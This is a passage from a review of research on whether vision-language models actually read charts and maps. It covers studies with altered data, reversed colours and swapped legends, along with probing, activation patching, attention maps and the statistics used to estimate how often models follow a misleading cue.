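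To estimate the effect of recalled knowledge, Chi and colleagues compared the models' scores on four kinds of question. The models scored about five points lower on identifying a diagram's parts, which should be the easiest task, than on the other three, where remembered facts could help. They call this a moderate effect. The questions may also differ in difficulty for other reasons. Even when the models received the facts as sentences, without an image, they scored two points lower on questions about parts.

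The evidence on model size is unclear. In the Qwen family, the gap between the parts questions and the others was smaller in larger models. Chi and colleagues interpret this as less reliance on recalled knowledge, but in their summary of the same experiment they describe this shortcut as more pronounced in larger models.

Chi and colleagues tested more directly for hints in the wording by replacing the diagrams with blank images and asking the questions about parts again. Chance level on these questions is 25%. They put the effect at about 15% and call it significant. The Qwen models relied heavily on the wording, but the largest did worse with a blank image than the smallest, which suggests that it relied on the wording less.

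In one example, the question was which colour represented the television channel ITV4 on a graph. Llama 90B noted that it had no key, reasoned that the colour would be distinct from those of the other channels, and correctly chose teal. One correct answer out of four options could be luck, but an average well above 25% can't be. Chi and colleagues had tried to discard questions that a model could answer without the diagram, but this kind of filtering evidently misses some.

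Their overall conclusion, that the models' performance "largely stems from shortcut behaviors", goes further than these figures support. If the 15% means 15 points above chance, the models averaged about 40% with a blank image and 80.6% with the diagram, so the diagram accounted for about half of their right answers on average. That share could be quite different for an individual model, because some did nearly as well without the diagram. All 15 are open models, so the test did not cover the leading commercial ones.

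### Benchmark charts with new data

*CHARTOGRAPHER* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) changed the data, as Hong and colleagues had done with the VLAT, instead of removing the image. It used questions from three published benchmarks: ChartQA, ChartMuseum and CharXiv, whose charts come from scientific papers.

GPT-5.2 wrote code to reproduce each chart, compared the result with the original, and revised the code up to five times. People reviewed the difficult cases. The code then drew ten new versions of each chart with different data. The chart type stayed the same, and the question was almost always identical. A separate program calculated the new answers. This produced 440 sets, each containing the original chart, a redrawn copy with the same data, and the ten new versions.

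The redrawn copy is a useful control. If a model fails on it, the new data can't be the reason. These are some of the results for the 142 ChartMuseum questions, in percent:

| Model | Original | Redrawn, same data | Redrawn, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.4 | 71.8 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0 | 70.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 54.9 | 39.2 |
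| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.0 | 42.3 | 33.9 |
| Average of 15 models | 45.0 | 44.9 | 36.2 |

Redrawing alone did not change accuracy on average, but new data lowered it by about nine points. The average drop was 18.2% relative to each model's original score.

The newer ChartMuseum scores in the first column don't show that models have overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini scored 63.0% on the full test in 2025 and 73.2% on the questions used for the newer scores, so those questions may be easier for it. Comparing OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 is fairer because both answered the same questions, and GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher.

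The drop was much smaller on ChartQA, at 4.3%, and the average on CharXiv rose by 1.1%. We would expect the ChartQA result if models mostly read printed values, because those values change with the data, like the updated caption in the infographic, and the shortcut still works. In one ChartMuseum example, the chart printed the number of seats each party won. The right answer changed from 47 to 72, and all the models shown in the paper got it right. A small drop on new data is therefore evidence against memorised answers, but it doesn't show that a model reads bars, areas or colours.

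Jiang and colleagues also looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly on the original chart. On ChartMuseum, the models got 51.2% of the new versions of these questions right on average. Part of the drop from 100% comes from selecting questions this way, because some of the original correct answers were lucky or fragile and would fail on any second attempt.

The 15 models gave 959 right answers in total on the original ChartMuseum charts. In 744 of these cases, or 78%, the same model was also right on a copy redrawn with the original data. With new data, the figure was about 55% when the models are weighted in the same way. So roughly half of the failures with new data would probably have occurred with the original data too.

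The remaining failures could come from memory, from a failure to notice the change, or from the new versions being harder to read. In one new version, a line peaked in a month whose name was missing from the axis, so the model had to infer the month. The researchers checked that the redrawn copies were about as difficult as the originals, but that check didn't cover the new versions.

The wrong answers help to separate these explanations, because a model that remembers the old answer should repeat it. The table covers ChartMuseum questions that a model had answered correctly on the original, in percent:

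| Models | Right on the new version | Repeated the old answer | Gave another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine commercial models | 57.9 | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| Six open models | 41.0 | 15.8 | 43.2 |

Only about a quarter of the failures repeat the answer given for the original chart, so memorisation is unlikely to be the main cause, though it may contribute. One original chart showed the ages at which people take up various activities, and watching television was the longest-lasting "time waster". On a version with new data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 again said that television lasted until age 32, which fitted the original better. The model may have remembered the original chart, or it may have missed the change because the two charts have a similar overall shape.

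### Training on pairs of altered charts

Altered charts can also be used to train models. In *Learning More from Less*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe ChartCF, for which they had GPT-5 edit the code behind 10,000 synthetic charts so that the answer to each chart's question changed. They kept the 4,000 pairs in which the two charts looked least alike.

The model was then trained to prefer whichever of the two answers fitted a given chart, and to assign an answer a higher probability with the chart it belonged to than with the altered one. In principle this discourages shortcuts, because both charts have the same question, and the model can't tell from it alone which answer is right.

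The table compares this with ordinary training on 300,000 examples from the same source. The scores are for CharXiv, in percent:

| Model | Before training | 300,000 ordinary examples | 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 68.0 | 69.7 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.4 | 67.4 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.6 | 74.0 | 75.4 |

The contrast between the two charts in each pair seems to matter, as well as the extra training data. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on the same 8,000 charts one at a time, it scored only 65.1%. On ChartQA, training on the pairs raised its score from 83.0% to 87.0%, but the other two models' scores changed by less than a third of a percentage point.

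Training on pairs that looked very similar helped little. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 61.8% after training on the more similar half of the 10,000 pairs, almost the same as before. This could be a problem for maps, where swapping two neighbouring shades can change the answer but barely changes the picture.

Bao and colleagues measured the gains on standard benchmarks, where shortcuts still lead to right answers. Their results therefore show that the models became more accurate, but not that they rely less on shortcuts. Testing the trained models on Jiang and colleagues' charts with new data would help show whether they rely less on memory.

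### Maps inside infographics

None of these studies tests whether a model needs the map in an infographic. InfographicVQA comes closest, because its annotators marked the questions that are based on a map, and Mathew and colleagues plotted their 2021 models' scores on those questions separately. But some questions are marked with more than one kind of evidence. For example, the annotators marked both the text and the map for a question about which cities Canada Post got the most media coverage in. A model's score on such questions can't show which of the two it used.

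Newer collections also contain maps. *ViInfographicVQA* (2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese infographics, lists maps among the elements its questions are based on, and some of Jiang and colleagues' altered charts are maps. Jiang and colleagues report results by benchmark and type of reasoning, but not separately for maps.

None of the charts in ChartQA's test set uses colour to show quantities, so ChartQA can't test whether models read values from colour. EncQA has charts that use colour this way and don't print the values. On some of them, each circle's colour stands for a number, and a legend gives the scale. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 always found the darkest or lightest circle when asked, but their estimates of a circle's value were within 5% only 16% of the time.

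If an infographic's caption were deleted, models like these could probably still find the darkest region on its map, but they would often get that region's value wrong. With the caption, they could get both right. Both models date from 2024, and Mukherjee and Ren limited GPT-4o to very short answers, so newer models may do better. To find out, an experimenter could change the data on the maps in real infographics, delete any text that gives the answer away, and ask models and people the same questions.

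## What the models' internal activity shows

When a model gives the wrong value for a region, it may have failed to encode the region's colour, lost that information in a later layer, or matched the colour to the wrong legend entry. These errors can't be told apart from the answer alone, so some researchers examine the hidden states that the model computes at every layer for each image patch and each word.

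### Decoding and patching

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has registered that region D on the five-region map is mid blue. They run the model on many maps with different colours and record the hidden states at one layer. Then, leaving the model unchanged, they train a simple decoder to predict D's colour from those states. The usual decoder, called a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the hidden-state numbers for each possible colour and picks the colour with the highest sum. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) credits Alain and Bengio with introducing the method in 2016.

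If the decoder is right on new maps, that layer contains D's colour in a form that a weighted sum can extract. If the decoder fails, the colour may be missing from the layer or stored in a form too complicated for a weighted sum.

Decoders can take shortcuts too. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained them on diagrams in which arrows connect coloured shapes labelled with letters. In pilot tests, some decoders predicted the colour of shape A almost perfectly by outputting whatever colour was in a patch, without identifying A. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams without shape A, for which the decoder had to predict that A was absent.

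Even when a decoder finds real information in the hidden states, the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether it does by copying hidden states from one run into another. For example, a researcher could make a copy of the five-region map and swap the legend labels for dark blue and mid blue, so that B's highest neighbour changes from C to D. The researcher runs the model on both maps, then runs it on the copy again with the legend's hidden states taken from the original map. If the answer changes from D back to C, those states affect the answer. A model that just picks the darkest neighbour would output C in all three runs.

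The results depend on what the researcher copies, and *FLIP* (2026) cautions that conclusions from such interventions can also vary with the behaviour, the examples and the measure chosen. Both methods require access to the hidden states, which outside researchers don't have for commercial models such as GPT-6.1 Sol. The decoding and patching results below therefore all come from open models, most of them small.

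### Scatter plots: the right position, then the wrong answer

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) used both methods on simple scatter plots. Each plot had 1 to 16 points at whole-number positions, and every point had its own combination of shape and colour, such as a red square. The questions covered the number of points, the position of one point, the distance between two, the highest or lowest point, and the mean.

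InternVL3 14B got 69.3% right, LLaVA-OneVision 7B 55.7% and LLaMA-3.2 11B 55%. All three always counted correctly when there was one point and never when there were 16. LLaMA-3.2 and InternVL3 often wrote out the points' coordinates before calculating, so an early misreading could make the final answer wrong. When asked to list every point, LLaMA-3.2 was 91% accurate on the simplest plots but only 20% accurate on crowded ones, while InternVL3 stayed close to perfect.

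Tartaglini and colleagues then trained a separate decoder for each of the 16 kinds of point and tested it on positions left out of its training. The decoders got every test position right in the vision encoders of all three models. So the encoders contained the correct coordinates even where the model wrote wrong ones.

The decoders were less accurate in the language model, which receives the encoder's output. For LLaVA-OneVision, accuracy dropped sharply there and did not recover. For LLaMA-3.2, it rose from layer to layer but never reached the encoder's level, and for InternVL3 it stayed fairly high. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the handoff from the vision encoder to the language model. InternVL3, where the coordinates stayed most readable, was also the best at listing them, which fits this conclusion, but the pattern covers only three models.

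However, the decoders had an easier task than the models. Each decoder was trained to find one kind of point, such as the red square, while the model has to work out from the question which point it needs. This difference could partly explain why a decoder can locate a point perfectly from the encoder's activity when the model still answers wrongly. Poor transfer of coordinates cannot explain all the errors, because InternVL3 could list the points on crowded plots almost perfectly but miscounted 16 points every time when it answered in its own way.

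A more direct test of the account was to start each model's reasoning with the correct coordinates. LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision then did substantially better on the basic questions but still made some errors. InternVL3's performance changed little, as we would expect of a model that already had the coordinates.

Tartaglini and colleagues also drew plots with 16 to 128 points and asked about the whole pattern, such as how strong a correlation was or which cluster a point belonged to. All three models did worse on these questions when given the correct coordinates. Similarly, the models Sun and colleagues tested did no better on clusters and trends when given a list of every region's value. In both cases, reading the individual values was not the main obstacle, although a list of 128 coordinates may also be distracting.

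Fine-tuning helped but did not solve the problem. With up to 100,000 training examples of both kinds of question, the three models' scores rose from 54.2–67.1% to 77.7–85.9%.

### Bar charts: following a value and a legend entry

Tartaglini and colleagues were mostly explaining failures. Niu and colleagues studied successes, using the plain bar charts with made-up names on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B could follow a swapped legend. They made pairs of charts that differed in one respect, such as the height of one bar, and patched hidden states from the original chart into the run on the altered one. They measured the effect by how far the model's preference moved back towards the original answer:

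M = log P(original answer) − log P(altered answer)

R = (M patched − M altered) / (M original − M altered)

P is the probability the model assigns to an answer. Suppose a bar stands at 25 on the original chart, where M is 8, and at 30 on the altered chart, where M is −8. If patching raises M from −8 to 4, R is 12/16, or 0.75. An R of 1 means the patch fully restored the preference for 25, and an R of 0 means it had no effect.

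To find where the models get a bar's value, Niu and colleagues changed the bar's height by one step on the axis. They then patched either the region around the top, where the original and altered charts differ, or the rest of the bar, which is the same in both, at the point where the image enters the language model. Patching the top gave an average R of 0.78 in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.94 in InternVL3.5, compared with 0.33 and 0.49 for the rest of the bar, although the top covered fewer than half as many patches. The models therefore rely mainly on the top of the bar, where a person would read the value.

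The rest of the bar still had some effect, even though its pixels hadn't changed. One reason may be that the vision encoder mixes information between patches, so the lower patches also carry some information about the bar's height. Another is that some patches on the border belong to both regions.

The legend experiment took two steps. Niu and colleagues exchanged two legend entries, ran the model on the altered chart, and restored the legend's original hidden states at an early layer. This brought back most of the preference for the original answer. At a deeper layer, they then reset the states of one other part of the input to their values from the altered chart, to see whether the legend's effect had passed through it. These are the values of R:

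| Part reset at the deeper layer | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Name of the series in the question | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Name of the category in the question | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| The bars in question | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Only the name of the series made a large difference. Apparently the models attach information from the legend to the matching word in the question, not to the bars in the picture. This route accounted for a bit under half of the legend's effect in Qwen2.5-VL and about a quarter in InternVL3.5, so other routes must account for the rest. The experiment doesn't establish what the internal states at the series name contain, though the colour of the series is an obvious candidate.

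The last experiment is the best evidence that these models work out the value from the chart. Suppose a bar reads 20, making it one step taller changes the value to 25, and doubling the numbers on the axis changes it to 40. Niu and colleagues took the bar's hidden states from the taller chart and the axis's hidden states from the doubled chart, and inserted both into a run on the original chart. The right answer for that combination is 50, which is not the answer for any of the three charts. InternVL3.5 ranked the combined answer first among the four possible answers in 99.6% of cases, and Qwen2.5-VL did so in 90.8%. A model that had memorised a chart, or that took its answer from a single nearby number, would not be expected to favour the combined answer.

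Niu and colleagues included only charts that both models read correctly before any patching, which excluded about half of the chart sets generated for the last experiment. Their results show how the models succeed on simple charts and can't explain why InternVL3.5-8B scored below chance when it compared regions on maps with reversed colours. Comparing regions also requires matching two of them to the legend, and they tested only one bar at a time.

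### Why the contour maps gave a different result

On contour maps, Kawakatsu and colleagues could barely decode the right answer from the image tokens, whereas the decoders for scatter plots were perfect. These results are compatible because the scatter plot decoders only had to recover the position of a red square, which is a property of one mark. Whether point A lies on a peak in a contour map depends on which ring encloses A, which number belongs to that ring, and how that number compares with the next one.

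Probing the image tokens may also be too early, because the model hasn't yet processed the question and so doesn't need to compute whether A is a peak. It is more telling that the right answer still couldn't be decoded just before the model replied. A fair comparison of the two kinds of picture would require decoding an intermediate fact from the contour maps, such as the value of A's own ring.

Yoshida and colleagues' results support the explanation that the tasks differ, because they found a similar contrast within one model and one set of diagrams. In Qwen3-VL-8B's vision encoder, decoders got better from layer to layer at reading the properties of single shapes, but stayed near chance on those of the arrows between shapes. The arrows' properties became easier to decode in the language model, at the words in the question that name the two shapes. Niu and colleagues also found legend information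 at a word in the question, so models may often do their binding at the question's words.

Qwen3-VL-8B correctly identified which way an arrow pointed only 53.9% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Decoders did better than chance, and Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the signal is present but the model has trouble using it. The evidence for arrows is modest, because the accuracy they report for the image comes from the best patch, and the best of many patches will beat chance by luck alone. They also damaged the hidden states with the most readable information. This affected the model's answers for several properties, so the model does use some of what a decoder can find.

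The vision encoder can also cause errors. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* that training improved how well the language model extracted information from charts, but that the encoder remained a critical bottleneck. Their finding is compatible with Tartaglini and colleagues' perfect decoders, because a few large shapes on a plain grid are much easier to encode than a dense published chart.

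None of these decoding and patching experiments used a choropleth map. If the same division applies, a region's colour should be easy to decode because it belongs to one mark. The region's legend class and its rank among its neighbours depend on relations between marks, so they should be harder to decode.

### Attention maps

Attention lets a model combine information from different patches and words, giving more weight to some than to others. An attention map colours the picture by these weights. A bright spot is not necessarily the source of the answer, even though the map resembles a record of where a person looked.

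Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, made such maps for a 12-question version of the VLAT. They multiplied each weight by a measure of how strongly it influenced the output, which is more informative than the weight alone. ChartGemma, a small model trained on chart questions, often highlighted the right place but answered wrongly. When asked which city's metro system had the most stations, it highlighted the correct bubble, Shanghai's, but answered "Beijing". On the choropleth map, it linked the names of states to their printed abbreviations, which is evidence that it read the labels but not that it read the values.

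Dong and Crisan argue that their maps would expose a memorised answer, because the model would fail to highlight the relevant part of the chart. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In its experiments with altered pictures, such as animals with the wrong number of legs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the altered part but often gave the answer that fits the familiar version. A model can therefore attend to the right region and still answer from memory.

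In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), LLaVA-1.5's attention was scattered in about 22% of the correct answers examined, mostly on questions about the whole scene, and tightly focused on the relevant object in about 15% of its failures. A question about a trend on a map might well need scattered attention, and in that case it wouldn't be a sign of a shortcut.

A bright patch is also hard to interpret because its hidden state may contain information from elsewhere in the picture. Tartaglini and colleagues found this when they patched the vision encoder. Swapping the patches that contained the points always changed the answer at the first layer, where it amounts to swapping the points themselves. In deeper layers, those patches mattered less and the surrounding ones kept or gained influence. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) likewise found that the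 image tokens that most affected an answer often lay outside the object in question, though they didn't test charts specifically.

Attention does carry some useful information. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that highlighting the evidence that a model's deep layers focus on made its answers more accurate. *ChartGaze* (2025) reports that training models to match their attention to people's eye movements on charts also made answers more accurate, though the training may have improved the models in other ways too.

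Changing attention is a better test than observing it. Kawakatsu and colleagues strengthened or weakened Qwen3.5 9B's attention to the whole contour plot. At several settings, the gap between control and conflict items was no longer significant, but only because accuracy on the control items fell from 62% to between 35% and 39%. The experiment varied how strongly the model attended to the plot, but not which parts it attended to. Dong and Crisan didn't test whether removing the highlighted parts of a chart would change the answer.

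### Written reasoning

A model's written explanation is easier to follow than an attention map, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) cites work in which models' reasoning rarely mentioned biases that came from an image, but more often mentioned cues stated explicitly in text.

On charts, Jiang and colleagues compared the explanations that three commercial models gave for an original chart and for a version with new data. An independent language model rated how much the second explanation reused specific claims from the first, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score was between 86 and 89 when a model had wrongly repeated its old answer, and between 58 and 66 when it had given a different wrong answer.

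Some of that difference is unavoidable, because two explanations of the same answer will share claims. But the explanations did not read like something recalled from memory. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly repeated its answer about television, for example, it described the red bars on the new chart one by one and gave the age at which each began. A user who saw only the explanation would take it for a careful reading. Jiang and colleagues say their comparison can't separate memory from misreading or chance.

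Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, tested whether what a model writes affects its answer. They made 1,077 questions about the sum, difference or comparison of two values in real charts from ChartQA. Five open models reported the two values for each question, calculated the answer from the correct values without the chart, and answered directly from the chart. InternVL3.5-8B reported the values correctly 90.3% of the time and calculated correctly 97.6% of the time, but its direct answers were right only 66.6% of the time. For about three quarters of the questions it got wrong when answering directly, it had both reported the values and calculated correctly. This resembles the result on the choropleth maps where models could match a region to its class but not compare two regions.

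Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model several times on the same questions, changing only what it had to write. These are the scores for two of the models, in percent:

| What the model learned to write | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, direct answer | 66.6 | 65.6 |
| The answer only | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| A meaningless placeholder, then the answer | 86.2 | 88.0 |
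| The answer, then the two values | 87.7 | 88.5 |
| The two values, then the answer | 93.7 | 95.0 |
| The two values, the calculation, then the answer | 93.9 | 94.2 |

Training the models to give only the answer brought most of the improvement, so many of the original errors were not due to a fixed inability to combine the two steps. The rest of the improvement came from writing the values before the answer. Writing them after the answer hardly helped, and neither did putting a placeholder before it, so the written values help produce the answer in these fine-tuned models.

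The values a model writes down don't always determine its answer. Across the five models, 2.7% to 6.3% of the correct answers to these questions came with a wrong value, and the share reached 18.2% on a harder set. Some of these errors are harmless, because a model can misread a bar slightly and still identify the taller of two bars. But if a model writes down one wrong value in a sum and still gets the right total, the total can't have come from the values it wrote.

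Asking an untrained model to write the values first helped much less than training it to do so. With such a prompt, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose only from 65.6% to 66.7%. It scored 90.6% when it wrote the values in one request and calculated from them in a second request that didn't include the chart. Without the chart, the model had to base its answer on the written values.

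## How the tests compare and what each can prove

Most of the evidence about commercial models comes from their answers to altered pictures, because outsiders can't decode or patch the models' internal activations. The table compares the main tests in which a cue conflicts with the right answer.

| Test | Cue | What changed | What stayed fixed | Did people answer the conflict items? | Did researchers count answers that match the cue? |
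|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAT with invented data | Remembered facts | Data | Chart types, names, questions | No | For one question |
| MAPWise, shuffled names | Remembered outlines | State names | Outlines, colours, values | No | No |
| MAPWise, moved values | Remembered facts | Each state's value | Names, outlines | No | No |
| Reversed map colours | Darkness | Colours on the map and in the legend | Regions, values, questions | No | No |
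| LegendBench, swapped labels | The old label–colour pairs | Which label has which colour | Data | Authors screened a sample | No |
| LegendBench, rotated legend | Position in the legend | Order of the entries | Data, lines, colours, questions | No | Yes |
| TerraArt contour plots | Nearest number | Places of two numbers | Lines, values, question | Two authors, on a sample | Yes |

FRIEDA and ChoroplethMap-Bench are missing because they have no conflict items.

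Human answers matter because an edit can also make an item harder. TerraArt's two readers found its conflict versions no harder, but the other tests provide little or no evidence about whether their edits made items harder.

### What each pattern of answers shows

In a large test, a score above chance is weak evidence of understanding. Given only the map, Gemma 3 4B scored 28.9% on ChoroplethMap-Bench, where guessing would score 27.6%. With 12,000 questions, Wei and colleagues could show that even this 1.3-point difference was statistically significant. The model got some information from the maps or the questions, but very little that helped it answer correctly.

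If accuracy falls to chance on conflict items, the edit has removed something the model needed, which could be the cue or the legibility of the picture. When Sun and colleagues made their maps harder to read by rotating them at random angles, InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy with ordered colours fell from 59.1% to 37.5%, and the gap between ordered and shuffled colours shrank from 12.8 points to about six. The gap shrank because the model was now close to guessing on both kinds of map, which left less accuracy for the shuffle to remove, and not because it had learned to use the legend. Faint noise in the pixels, which barely affected accuracy, left the gap at 12.7 points. A small gap is therefore reassuring only when accuracy on the control items is high.

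Accuracy well below chance is more informative. If unfinished replies and fixed answers can't explain it, something must be making the model favor wrong answers.

Counting the answers that match the cue can show whether the cue is influencing them. This works best with several wrong options, as in the rotated legends, where Qwen3.5-27B gave the legend position more often than the right rank. With two options, every wrong answer matches the cue, whatever caused the error. Kawakatsu and colleagues avoided this problem on weather charts by testing the binding step directly, asking models which of two printed pressures belonged to the smallest labelled line around point A. Gemma-4 31B was right 91% of the time when that line's number was the closer of the two and 48% when it was not, and eight of the ten open models had a significant drop. Confusion about high and low pressure can't explain these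 errors, because the question wasn't about that.

The best evidence that a model uses part of a picture is that its answer changes correctly when that part changes. A change alone isn't enough. On TerraArt's conflict items, GPT-6 Luna gave 111 wrong answers on 70 pairs of peaks and pits, so it must have got both plots wrong in at least 41 pairs. In those pairs, if it finished its replies, it changed its answer when the printed values changed, but in the wrong direction.

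If a model correctly changes its answer after an edit to a chart or map, that is evidence only about how it handles that kind of edit. For example, InternVL3.5-8B changed its answers correctly when legends were swapped on simple bar charts, but not when colours were reversed on maps.

### How often does a model follow the cue?

For questions with two options, a short calculation turns the two accuracies into an estimate. Suppose that a model reads correctly on a share r of the items, follows the cue on a share s, and guesses on the rest. Reading is right in both versions, the cue is right only on control items, and half of the guesses are right:

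control accuracy = r + s + (1 − r − s)/2

conflict accuracy = r + (1 − r − s)/2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives s, and adding them gives r:

s = control − conflict

r = control + conflict − 1

Kawakatsu and colleagues don't make this calculation, and they caution that the drop alone can't separate a model that sometimes takes the near number from one that always does. Their accuracies on the contour plots give these estimates:

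| Model | Control | Conflict | Follows the cue (s) | Reads correctly (r) | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.986 | 0.586 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.49 | −0.09 | 0.60 |

Sol would have read about 80 of the 140 questions correctly, followed the near number on 56 and guessed on four. Luna would have read only four correctly.

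The estimates assume that the cue is always right on control items and always wrong on conflict items, which TerraArt's design ensures. They also assume that the model reads, follows the cue and guesses at the same rates in both versions. This is doubtful, since the right number is further from A in the conflict version. Suppose that Sol never follows the near number, but reads only 17% of the items when the right number is far from A and guesses on the rest. Its conflict accuracy would be 0.17 + 0.83/2 = about 0.585, almost exactly what it scored. Sol's two accuracies are therefore compatible with an s of either 0.40 or zero.

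Luna scored 0.21 on the conflict items, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even if it read none of them correctly and guessed whenever it didn't follow the cue, it would have to follow the cue on at least 1 − 2 × 0.21, or 58%, of them to score so low. This lower limit doesn't depend on the control items, so it holds even if the conflict items are harder to read. That is the main reason a score below chance is stronger evidence that a model follows the cue than a large drop that stops at chance.

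Qwen3.8 27B has an r of −0.09, but a model can't read a negative share of the items. The calculation also assumes that half of all guesses are right, whereas Qwen's 32 unfinished replies to conflict questions all count as wrong. Without them, its conflict accuracy was 27%. Its d′ on the control items, which also excludes unfinished replies, was 2.17, corresponding to an accuracy of at most about 86%. For the questions it answered, r would then be at most 0.13. This limit is rough, because Qwen may have left different questions unanswered in the two versions.

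A negative r can also arise by chance. GLM-4.6V-Flash answered every conflict question and still had an r of −0.10, but with 140 questions the standard error is about 0.06.

With three options, s is still the difference between the accuracies, but r becomes (3 × conflict + s − 1)/2. For the comparison questions on maps with ordinary and reversed colours, s is 0.33 and r is −0.07 for InternVL3.5-8B, 0.43 and −0.03 for Qwen3.5-9B, and 0.30 and 0.04 for GLM-4.6V-Flash. The slightly negative values could arise if the models seldom answered "equal", because they would then miss questions with that answer in both versions more often than a guesser would. All three values of r are close to zero, which suggests that these models rarely used the legend to compare two regions.

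### Comparing the same question in both versions

Accuracy hides which questions a model got right. Sol's results on the contour plots, question by question, were:

| | Conflict version right | Conflict version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Control version right** | 81 | 57 |
| **Control version wrong** | 1 | 1 |

The sign test uses only the 58 questions on which the two versions had different results. If the placement of the numbers made no difference, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 57 to 1, in either direction, is

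p = 2 × (1 + 58) / 2⁵⁸ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁶

An effect this large would be obvious without pairing, which matters more for small effects. Suppose a model gets 112 of 140 control items right (80%) and 105 conflict items (75%), because seven questions went from right to wrong and none went the other way. The sign test gives a p of 2/2⁷, or 0.016. With different questions in each version, the same two accuracies would be only one standard error apart, since one set might have contained more hard questions. A five-point difference would then need about 530 questions in each version to reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

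Mukhopadhyay and colleagues asked the same questions about their original and altered maps, so they could have used this test, but they published only total scores. Gemini answered 29 yes-or-no questions correctly on one set of maps and 31 on the other, so anywhere from two answers to dozens could have changed.

The counts also offer a check on the estimates of r and s. If a model tossed a coin in each version, it would get a quarter of its guessed questions right in the conflict version and wrong in the other. For Sol, that would be one question, which matches the actual count. For Luna, it would be about 12, but the actual count was only four, so Luna probably gave the same answer in both versions for many of the questions it guessed. The estimates still hold, because a fixed answer is also right half the time.

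A peak and its matching pit share every line, so the 140 questions aren't fully independent. Kawakatsu and colleagues therefore repeated their tests, treating each pair of plots as a single unit, and 49 of 50 decisions stayed the same. The exception was Qwen3.8 27B's drop on the weather charts, which was no longer significant.

A tiny p-value for one model is also weak evidence about other models. Sun and colleagues analysed every answer and found that the odds of a right answer were 1.49 times as high with ordered colours as with shuffled ones. When they allowed the effect of shuffling to differ between model families, the standard error grew almost eightfold. The effect remained significant, but asking more questions can't make up for testing few model families.

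### Competence and performance

A model may fail a test and still have the ability the test is meant to measure. Cognitive scientists call the underlying ability competence and what someone does on a particular occasion performance, a distinction that comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines, using infants and chimpanzees as examples. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they know more than their clumsiness suggests. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this could be because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught sign language to one chimpanzee. It learned some words but not the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees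 and humans differ in competence.

A test score can also overstate what a model understands. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety, and argues that researchers who study language models look almost exclusively for cases like the first.

The research on maps and charts contains possible cases of both. On ordinary maps, a model can appear to read the map by picking the darkest region, while GPT-6.1 Sol's near-perfect score on the magnified crop suggests an ability that it often failed to show on the full plot. In LegendBench, Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 53.7% of the reasoning questions correctly, and 79.5% when it had got all the earlier steps right. Some of that rise must come from selection, since a chart with an easy legend is probably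 easier to reason about too. Still, many of its reasoning errors seem to have started with misreading the chart.

Firestone recommends putting people and machines under similar limits, or adapting the task to each. For the reversed maps, this could mean lifting the 64-token limit on the models' answers, or giving people only a second or two to reply.

Qwen3.8 27B's drop on the contour plots doesn't seem to come from a lack of room to reason. When Kawakatsu and colleagues switched on its reasoning and let it write up to 24,000 tokens, the drop remained in all four versions of the test, including the magnified crop. Like the chimpanzee's trouble with sign language, this result makes a superficial explanation less likely, though it can't rule out all such explanations.

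Human scores need the same care. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks while models get none of these. The six trained students who scored high on shuffled colours in Sun and colleagues' test rested for 10 to 20 minutes after every 50 questions, and a hurried newspaper reader might do much worse.

### What it takes to grasp a map

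People disagree about what these results mean partly because they disagree about what "grasping" a map requires. For many practical purposes, right answers on ordinary maps are enough. Someone who asks a model which county has the highest unemployment wants the right county, which on most published maps is the darkest one.

A model can score well on ordinary maps by recalling last year's rates, and its score doesn't show that it will fail when the rates change. This matters because people often consult a map to learn something they don't expect. I think accuracy on ordinary maps therefore can't define understanding a map, though it remains a reasonable way to choose a tool for a narrow job.

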